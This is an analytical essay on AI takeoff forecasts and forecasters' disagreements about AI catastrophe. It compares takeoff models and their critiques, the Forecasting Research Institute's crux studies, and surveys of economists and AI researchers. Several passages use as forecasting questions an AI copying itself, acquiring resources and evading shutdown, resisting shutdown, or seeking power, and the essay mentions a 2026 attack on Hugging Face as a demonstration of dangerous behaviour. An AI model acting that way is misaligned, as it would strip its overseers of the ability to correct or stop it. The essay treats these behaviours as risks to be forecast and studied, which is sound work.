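A research team working 32 times as fast would do a generation's work in a year, while few people outside the company would notice a team working 1.2 times as fast. Sceptics and enthusiasts can use the same formula and differ over one number, which is about as close as this debate comes to a disagreement purely over estimates.

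The AI Futures Model sets the substitution parameter between labour and computing at −0.15. METR's simpler model sets it at zero, which Kwa defends on the grounds that the ratio of labour to computing changes only by 10 to 100 times in the period that matters. The table supports him. The two settings give a pace of 2.9 and 3.2 for a tenfold change, and 6.8 and 10 for a hundredfold change. But at −1 the pace already levels off near 2.

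Existing measurements do not show which value of ρ is right. *GATE* cites estimates for whole economies that put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. In this example, those values give ceilings of about 1.8 and 100, so the measured range includes both the modest speed-up and the explosion. Nobody knows whether estimates for whole economies apply to AI research.

The ceiling is also not fixed. It rises in proportion to E, so a company that doubles its computing doubles the fastest pace it can reach. Lifland adds that once a company has a vast amount of AI labour, it can turn to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. That would change ρ, or the weights, during the takeoff, and a model that holds them constant would miss the change.

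### Feedback and organisations

None of the three models properly represents Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about real-world feedback. *GATE* lists the lack of data among its limitations and suggests that this could make its dates too early, especially for tasks that involve physical experiments. The AI Futures Model in effect assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland's settings gave late 2030 for the automated coder, but he adjusted his forecast by hand to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages.

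Raising the training requirement is a poor substitute for modeling feedback directly, because faster research doesn't speed up the collection of feedback as it can speed up progress in computing. Suppose an AI for some trade needs a thousand times as much practical experience as it has now, and the amount of testing can safely no more than triple each year. Getting there takes a little over six years, even if research goes fifty times as fast.

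The AI Futures Project would answer, as it did about self-driving cars, that a better AI learns more from each example. If the system needs only a tenth of the experience, the wait falls to about four years, and if it needs a hundredth, to about two. Somebody could build this into a takeoff model, but as with Tom's insurers in the flooded town, adding a single number would not be enough. The model would need a variable for practical experience, a limit on how fast experience can grow, and a link from AI's abilities to how much experience it needs. The limit would also have to depend on public trust, which depends on how reliable the AI already is.

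Slow organisational change seems easier to fit, because GATE has three frictions that users can switch on: investors are unsure how far automation will go, research is underfunded, and workers never find new tasks after AI takes over their old ones. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found that even with all three on, growth became explosive around the point of full automation. When AI could do 40% of tasks, the world economy was growing by 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peaks.

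But Narayanan and Kapoor describe different frictions. They expect hospitals, courts and firms to be slow to hand tasks to AI at all. In GATE, the planner hands over each task as soon as doing so is worthwhile, and the delay comes later, when displaced workers cannot move to other work. Increasing GATE's frictions therefore does not test the normal-technology claim. Epoch AI says that later versions may include rules that stop AI from taking over jobs such as lawyer or judge.

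Davidson dealt with the same problem outside his equations. His model estimates when AI *could readily* do a task, and he separately estimated how long people would take to let AI do it. If AI is aligned with human wishes, he expected its use to grow from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks in about ten years, while its ability to do those tasks would grow by the same amount in roughly three. He cited the usual delays with new technology, opposition from workers, and caution about handing decisions to machines. He was unsure of this, partly because a superhuman AI might persuade regulators to allow its use.

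Davidson also noticed that slow organisations could make the jump from modest to full automation more abrupt. An AI that can do a fifth of a job is of little use until the employer has reorganised the rest, which normally takes decades, but an AI that can do the whole job needs much less reorganisation. If the second arrives only a few years after the first, the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect might not happen. They could answer that an AI able to do a whole job still needs permission to do it, and the model has no variable for permission.

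### The shape of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. His main complaint was about its "superexponential" curve, which the team gave about 40% probability. On this curve the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time (4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on). The doubling times add up to no more than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

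The starting and target horizons therefore hardly matter. Even a horizon that starts at one nanosecond reaches a trillion years in under four years. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the team's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

Titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He drew six curves in all, each with a plausible rationale, and their forecasts for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. He argued that with so few data points, the choice of curve determined the forecast, and extra parameters made this harder to see.

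Kokotajlo and Lifland paid him $500 for finding mistakes but kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the critique would not change their median much, and later said it plausibly would. They also challenged critics to produce a better model. Lifland thinks a forecaster should include every relevant factor, even where the evidence is weak.

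The project's next model supports titotal's point about structure. On a like-for-like comparison, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, where the old one had said January 2027. The AI Futures Project explains the five years roughly as follows:

- **New parameter estimates:** about one year.
- **Slower expected growth in computing and staff:** about one year.
- **A smaller boost from AI before full automation:** about two years. The old model had ignored the rising difficulty of finding software improvements, and it had a bug.
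- **Counting experiments as an input to research:** about one year.

About three of the five years came from changing the equations. The project says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. Two of them, ideas getting harder to find and limits on experiments, are the kind of bottleneck sceptics had pointed to. Adding them moved the date by a few years, not decades.

Kwa's simpler model partly answers titotal. It has eight parameters and uses neither time horizons nor a superexponential curve. AI gets ever closer to doing all AI research but never reaches 100%, and people limit the pace of the remaining work. Even with these cautious choices, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. To push the median beyond 2036, Kwa had to assume both that AI's growing abilities translate slowly into automation and that software improvements quickly get harder to find.

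This shows that a fast result does not depend on the curve titotal criticized, but the simpler model is not independent evidence. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and took its values from other forecasting models and from asking around. He doubts that anyone can test it against the past, because AI did little AI research before 2025. The model also assumes that enough effective compute will bring AI close to doing every research task, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. One of titotal's six curves levels off, which Kwa's model could produce only if chips and software stopped improving.

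### Numbers for events without precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor objected more basically in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and called the practice of making them "pseudo-quantification". A good probability, they said, comes either from a record of similar events, such as insurers' records of car crashes, or from a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate the paths of asteroids. Neither exists for human extinction by AI, so the figures are personal judgements that look like measurements. Governments that restrict people's freedom based on such figures, they argued, cannot justify doing so to those who judge the risk differently.

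The AI Futures Project concedes much of this, saying that data support only some of the values in its model and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". It argues that writing guesses down lets other people see which ones matter, and that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone.

The objection is strongest for the late stages of a takeoff, where we have nothing to compare a superhuman AI's research taste with. Kokotajlo himself trusts the model less there than on earlier dates. The objection is weaker for the automated coder, since forecasters can check their estimates of coding speed against new studies every few months and will know within a few years who was closer.

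Any vote on licensing implies a view of whether the danger is likely enough to justify the burden, even if the voter refuses to give a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is to prefer measures that help at any probability, such as stronger defences. Titotal's critique ends with similar advice, to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. But a government considering a burdensome restriction still has to judge how likely the danger is.

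Lifland has some sympathy with people who reject a model's framework and not just its settings, and he feels somewhat the same way about other people's models, particularly GATE. But he denied that his team's 2025 takeoff model assumed an explosion. Many of its simulations had none, and in a tenth of them superintelligence did not arrive this century. He said anyone who doubted the explosion could enter their own values and get a probability below 50%. A commenter in the same discussion thought this missed the point, because a few basic assumptions, such as whether AI can greatly expand chip production, determine the conclusion before anyone changes the settings.

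Lifland is right that his model can produce slow takeoffs, but they differ from the future that the normal-technology account describes. In the simulations where takeoff stalls, AI progress is held back by a shortage of computing power or good ideas, and it resumes once more chips arrive. No simulation contains a very capable AI whose effects remain gradual because hospitals, courts and customers are slow to change.

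### The same date for different reasons

The normal-technology claims about AI research itself can be entered into the takeoff models as settings. Someone who thinks experiments limit research can lower ρ, and someone who expects reliability to improve slowly can stop the doublings from getting easier. These changes delay the automated coder by five to twenty years, to 2049 at the latest. That is still 26 years before 2075, the earliest year in which Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to have lost their advantage in most jobs, and it applies only to coding.

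Extreme settings can bring the model closer to the normal-technology view. Lifland's own forecast leaves a 10% chance that no automated coder exists before 2085, so his range already includes dates like Narayanan and Kapoor's. But the simulations with such late dates are slow because progress inside the laboratory is slow, which is not why Narayanan and Kapoor expect late dates. If we learned that a company's AI had made AI research ten times as fast, those simulations would become very unlikely, but Narayanan and Kapoor would keep their forecast.

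The normal-technology account's claims about feedback, permission and organisational change would need a different model, in which AI's capabilities and its spread through society affect each other. The two camps could still argue about the numbers in such a model. A fast-takeover advocate, for example, might set the value of outside experience close to zero. But someone would first have to write equations that each side agreed described its view.

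## Looking for near-term events that would change minds

Two people who cannot agree on a model can still compare their expectations, without writing equations for hospitals or courts. Each says how likely a terrible outcome is, which event in the next few years would change that estimate, and what the new estimate would be. If one event would bring their estimates together, they can wait to see whether it happens.

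The two sides choose a distant question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and look for an event that will clearly have happened or not within a few years. Each side estimates how likely the event is and says what it would believe about the distant question if the event happened. They then calculate what each side would believe if it didn't. Finally, they work out how far apart they would be in each case and average the two gaps, weighted by how likely each case is. Forecasters call the near-term question a crux if its answer would change someone's mind about the distant one.

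The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, has tried to find such events with people who disagree about AI catastrophe. Its worried participants resemble the fast-takeover camp, and its sceptics share the normal-technology camp's expectation that the world changes slowly. The match is loose, because the sceptics gave probabilities for everything, which Narayanan and Kapoor decline to do, and were chosen for doubting extinction, not for any view about how technology spreads.

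### What an answer is worth

An event can be alarming and still make a poor crux, because it will almost certainly not happen. The institute therefore scores each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the distant question from the answer. The score uses a standard measure of uncertainty. If a person gives the distant outcome a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

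H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. If the near-term event has probability *c*, and the person would believe p₁ after it happened and p₀ after it failed to happen, then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Suppose Alice gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will soon copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it does not. Her uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average about 0.213 once she knew the answer, a reduction of about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.217. The question would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, which counted as a good score in the institute's studies.

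In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used the measure to test whether careful interviews produce better questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to build a tree of events leading towards or away from extinction, with a probability on each branch, and offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of them against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

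Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best of these interview questions was whether AI systems will take away basic freedoms on a large scale by then, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. It gave the superforecasters 3.55% of what they could learn. The best question overall, about AI causing mass deaths and governments responding badly by 2050, gave them 6.34%, and the best popular question gave them 0.28%. Eight people made these ratings, spending at most a minute on each question, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But popular questions about AI are clearly a bad place to look for cruxes, and even the best question would leave more than 90% of the uncertainty.

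### A tournament and a second attempt

The studies began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for accuracy and for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either side's view.

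Scott Alexander thought the result might only reflect a lack of time, because many participants had not met the arguments for AI extinction before and a few months of discussion amid a dozen other questions was probably not enough. The institute designed its next study, an adversarial collaboration, partly to test that objection. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this method as getting researchers with clashing models to design tests of their competing predictions together.

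Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The long-term question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

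| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with the small movement on the concerned side. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited politicians' and the public's response to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. The two groups also understood each other's views. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each gave a list close to the one that side's own members gave. Alexander's objection doesn't explain this result, though it may explain some of the tournament's.

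### A twentieth of the gap

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions, which participants considered for about ten minutes each, and then chose four for about an hour's thought. The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

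The pair whose result was the median for this question had the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two gaps, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's odds into a single 22% chance that METR finds the abilities. They expected this question, the best anyone found, to close 5.35% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. A plain weighted average gives about one point, and the difference is probably due to their logarithmic scoring.

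A positive finding from METR would raise Yael's estimate by nearly eight points and barely change Blake's, so they would disagree more than before. Their estimates would move closer mainly if METR found nothing, because Yael's would then fall.

They also disagree about how much the gap between them will narrow while they wait. Nobody can coherently expect news to lower their own estimate on average, since they would then have reason to lower it today. Yael would move to 30.5% with a finding and 19.4% without one, and because she gives the finding a 31.5% chance, these average to the 22.9% she started with. She does not expect Blake to move either, so she expects the gap to stay the same. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so he expects Yael to be reassured and the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points. The expected narrowing is therefore mostly one side's prediction that the other will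 turn out to be wrong.

### How far one event can move a belief

Simple arithmetic limits how useful any crux can be to a sceptic. A person's overall belief in catastrophe must equal the average of their beliefs with and without the event:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

The last term cannot be negative, so c × p₁ cannot exceed *p*. A person's belief after the event can therefore be at most *p*/*c*, the prior belief divided by the probability of the event. For a sceptic who starts at 0.1%, the limits are these:

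| Chance the sceptic gives the event | Highest belief it can lead to |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

If a sceptic gives an event a 10% chance and says it would raise their estimate to 5%, their estimate today should be at least 0.5%. A sceptic whose current estimate is lower than that would be contradicting themselves. Only an event they think very unlikely could raise their estimate that much.

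The concerned can change their estimates much more. Someone at 25% could drop to zero after an event they thought 50% likely, provided they would rise to 50% if it didn't happen. A likely event can therefore produce large agreement only if the concerned lower their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would close much of the gap, since if one existed they would already disagree less.

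This makes the twentieth look less remarkable, and perhaps even inevitable. But the sceptics did not come close to their limit, so something besides a low starting point was holding them back. The median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance, so it could have raised a 0.1% belief to as much as 10%, but the median answer was 1%. The sceptics gave about a 0.25% chance to AI killing people in two incidents of growing size. There the limit was 40% and the median answer was 1.3%.

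### Far-apart priors, or a different reading of the evidence

If the groups differed only in their starting beliefs, or priors, they would agree about how strongly each event points to catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, implies that sceptics and concerned people would then get the same ratio when they divided the odds of catastrophe if an event happens by the odds if it does not. That ratio depends only on how likely the event is in worlds heading for catastrophe and in safe ones. The group medians in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* allow a rough check of this prediction.

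| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk without it, then with it | Odds change by | Sceptics: risk without it, then with it | Odds change by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds AI can copy itself, get resources and evade shutdown | 22.8%, 25% | × 1.1 | 0.10%, 1.0% | × 10 |
| The computing needed for a leading AI result falls a hundredfold in a month | 23.1%, 32% | × 1.6 | 0.10%, 0.30% | × 3 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 16.7%, 28% | × 1.9 | 0.02%, 1.0% | × 50 |
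| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 32.4%, 6% | ÷ 7.5 | 0.10%, 0.10% | None |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 23.8%, 2% | ÷ 15 | 0.10%, 0.10% | None |

The two groups' multipliers do not match. A solution to alignment on paper would almost end the concerned group's worry and leave the sceptics' odds unchanged, while the METR finding would multiply the sceptics' odds by ten and barely change those of the median concerned participant. Each median may come from a different person, so a row may not describe any real pair of people, and the odds in the third row rest on a tiny figure. But the differences are too large and too regular to be noise in the priors. The groups disagree about what the events mean. Even if each multiplier is treated as another parameter, the two sides would need to settle a separate number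 for every piece of news, which is close to what it means to disagree about evidence.

The hundredfold fall in computing matters most for the argument between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor, because both the concerned and the sceptics took it as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. If it happened, the concerned would put the chance of catastrophe at 32% and the sceptics at 0.3%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 100 after they agreed that self-improvement had arrived, so their main disagreement cannot be about when it will arrive.

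Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably sensible, since when a trusted colleague changes their mind, it suggests that surprising evidence has turned up. The concerned group would also update if superforecasters did, but the median sceptic would not update at all if alignment researchers did.

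Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest to starting assumptions. The sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly and distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned start from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, and are more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to its conclusion. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) found something similar in podcast interviews, which they report in *Why They Disagree*.

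### Bad questions and quick answers

The questions might have been poor, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that wording mattered. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, yet the median member of each group placed no value on a question about four published demonstrations of this. One participant thought a demonstration would be easy to stage, and another said the result would depend entirely on who judged it. Better questions about the same idea, including the METR question, were among the strongest cruxes.

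People's expectations can also affect how they picture an event before it happens. Asked to imagine an AI that resists shutdown, someone who fears AI may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that technically meets the definition. They are then answering different questions, even though the wording is the same. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person instead adopt the structure of another's reasoning and fill in their own probabilities. The post presents the institute's study as a comparison of which events matter to whom, and its proposed exercise would at least show where two people's reasoning diverges. It is like Ada inviting Tom to put his own numbers into her sum, and it carries the same risk that the sum leaves out the flood map.

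The 2030 limit is the more obvious possible explanation, because seven years may be too short to reveal much about the following seventy. One question in the study asked whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070. From the answer, the concerned group would have learned nearly 9% of the most they could learn, several times more than their median member would have learned from any question about 2030. But the median sceptic would have learned almost nothing, and the gap between the two groups would have widened by about 5%.

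Rosenberg and colleagues put the METR question to people twice, with slightly different wording, which allows a check on whether haste affected the answers. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 40% chance after about ten minutes' thought and 25% after an hour. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe after such a finding rose from 0.25% to 1%. Successive incidents of AI killing people would have raised the concerned group's estimate to 37% in the quick version but lowered it to 17% in the fuller one. Individual answers were unstable, but the main result barely changed, since the quick METR question would have closed 5.7% of the median pair's gap and the careful one 5.4%.

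So bad wording and haste explain why particular numbers look odd, but not why the groups stayed apart. Combining questions might help more. Rosenberg and colleagues never asked what people would believe if several surprises happened together, and events such as AI writing AI and AI evading shutdown would probably occur in the same future. Twenty unrelated questions that each closed a twentieth of the remaining gap would leave about a third of the original gap, and related questions would leave more.

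The tournament's organisers also suspect that people may look for confirmation of their views when nobody will be around to check their forecasts. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The same would apply to confident sceptics, since their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked any sooner.

### The next thousand years

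The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The questions covered extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being caused by AI within the next thousand years. The median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

Widening the harm did not produce this agreement by itself. The concerned put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the additional centuries, together with the less deadly outcomes. The concerned put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the whole period. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But their median dates for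 AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

Those last two answers look much like the argument about diffusion. The sceptics expect extremely capable machines within the century, but think it would then take 350 years or more for the machines to be in charge. Some said a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that a mind without physical abilities could do only limited harm.

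The thousand-year figures deserve less weight than the others. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead, and a group can reach 30% by adding up several vague disasters over forty generations without explaining in much detail how they would happen. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the summary, objected to the focus on extinction. He thought other extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, though he shared most of the concerned group's other estimates.

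The sceptics did not find their own numbers comforting. One compared a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity and wrote that both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Under the earlier test for a policy dispute, that sceptic and a concerned participant might well vote the same way.

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 did

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters' median and five years earlier than the experts'.

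The tournament's short-term results give no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of AI extinction to the superforecasters', or the reverse, although the two estimates differed eightfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) examined whether short-term accuracy supported trusting the experts about extinction, once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The test is limited, because many of the 38 questions concerned subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

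The participants' answers in 2023 implied that most technical progress would barely change their estimates of catastrophe. The concerned gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may already meet that condition, if they survive checking. According to the 2023 answers, this should raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.12% and slightly reassure the concerned, lowering theirs from about 24% to 20%. American economic growth of 4% a year would not have changed the estimate of the median member of either group. People who debate AI's future using benchmark scores and growth figures are mostly citing evidence that neither side, when asked, thought relevant to catastrophe.

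The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views where theory had not, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one. It does not settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things in the wild and stays open until the end of 2030.

The best source on how a wider set of people has responded is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI scientists, policy researchers and others every month, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts had been split between two closed worldviews, they would have disagreed more with each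 other and been less uncertain individually, so as a group they look less divided than the people Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen because they disagreed.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047, so they are no longer the slower group on this question. Both dates are at least fifteen years after the fast-takeover authors' medians and about 25 years before 2075, the date implied by Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about jobs.

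The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In a 2026 survey wave on whether AI could set off an explosion in its own capabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was doing so substantially. But even a corrected date would reveal little about the risk of catastrophe, because the 2023 groups agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100 and still differed more than a hundredfold on how likely it was to be catastrophic.

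The panel has since begun to forecast risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a wave on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, and on nearer events, such as a smaller disaster or a government restricting the release of a model. Because the panel includes all kinds of experts, a change in its median cannot show whether the concerned or the sceptics of 2023 have changed their estimates. Most of the questions those 22 people answered resolve in 2030. If an event they were asked about has happened by then, the sceptics will either raise their estimates by the amounts they wrote down or explain why it was not the kind of event they had in mind.

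## Comparing economists with AI researchers

Economists tend to forecast modest gains from AI, while people who build it often forecast upheaval. The University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. This split resembles the one between the normal-technology and fast-takeover accounts, and it could have two causes. Economists might doubt that AI will become very capable, which would be a difference in estimates. Or they might accept that it will but expect the economy to respond differently, which would be closer to a difference in structure.

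The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. Testing this requires asking both professions about the same AI, but earlier surveys mostly asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people and economists whether AI would raise growth.

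### One imagined AI, two professions

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI professionals (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI in 2030:

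- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents.

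A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person does today. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

The two professions almost agreed about AI progress. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and the average AI professional gave 62%. Economists gave the rapid scenario alone a 14% chance. Participants then made an overall forecast of the American economy, allowing for all their uncertainty, and a separate forecast under each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050, overall and under rapid progress. Growth rates are averages over the five years before 2050.

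| Forecast for 2050 | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI professionals, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 2.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
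| Workers' share of national income | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 40% | 62% | 60% |

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it also rises when workers get more machines.

Even the economists expect rapid AI progress to have large effects. The share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, a level not seen since before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. But all of these figures have historical parallels, and neither group's median forecast is close to the 30% annual growth that economists call explosive. The AI professionals expect faster growth than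 the economists do but a lower income for the median household, because they think more of the gains will go to the owners of capital.

In the last row, both professions expect AI to assist with about 60% of working hours by 2050. This rules out the simplest explanation of the growth gap, that economists expect slower adoption. The measure is imperfect, since a factory with no workers has no assisted hours, but it suggests that the professions disagree about how widespread AI would affect output.

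The productivity row is stranger, because if both groups expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year, the AI professionals' extra growth has to come from more labour or more capital, and they expect fewer people to work. They may expect investment in machines to more than make up for the lost labour. Some of them may also have been unsure what total factor productivity measures.

### A second sample with computer scientists

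People who work in AI policy are not AI researchers, so the comparison that better fits the question comes from a shorter version of the survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel took it in February 2026, and 51 computer scientists answered separately from the economists and the AI professionals. Karger and colleagues report these medians:

| | Economists (54) | Computer scientists (51) | AI professionals (126) |
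|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Growth in 2030, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Growth in 2050, overall | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2050, if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 50% | 52% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, but expected it to raise growth more. Cunningham's explanation would predict the reverse. The two groups' overall forecasts of growth in 2050 were identical, so a survey that asked only for that figure would have found no disagreement between them.

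The forecasts also have a long upper tail that the medians don't show. A quarter of the computer scientists expected growth of 10% or more in 2050 if progress is rapid, and a quarter of the economists expected 5.6% or more.

Karger and colleagues then measured how much individual uncertainty and each kind of disagreement contributed to the spread of forecasts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI accounted for 16%, and disagreement about the likelihood of each level for 0.3%. The economists did disagree a good deal about the pace of AI progress, and the middle half put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists' forecasts for the economy differ mainly because they disagree about the effects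 of capable AI.

The 0.3% is so small partly because the participants think AI's pace has little effect on growth. Suppose two people agree that rapid progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.4 points. If they both thought rapid progress would raise growth to 30%, their forecasts would differ by 11 points. The method can also give the opposite answer, as it does in Karger and colleagues' own made-up example. Two forecasters give rapid progress a 40% and a 10% chance and expect it to add about four to six points to growth, and they disagree more because of AI's pace than because of its effects. So the result holds for people who expect AI to have moderate effects, but it doesn't show that the pace of AI would be unimportant in a group that included many people like Kokotajlo.

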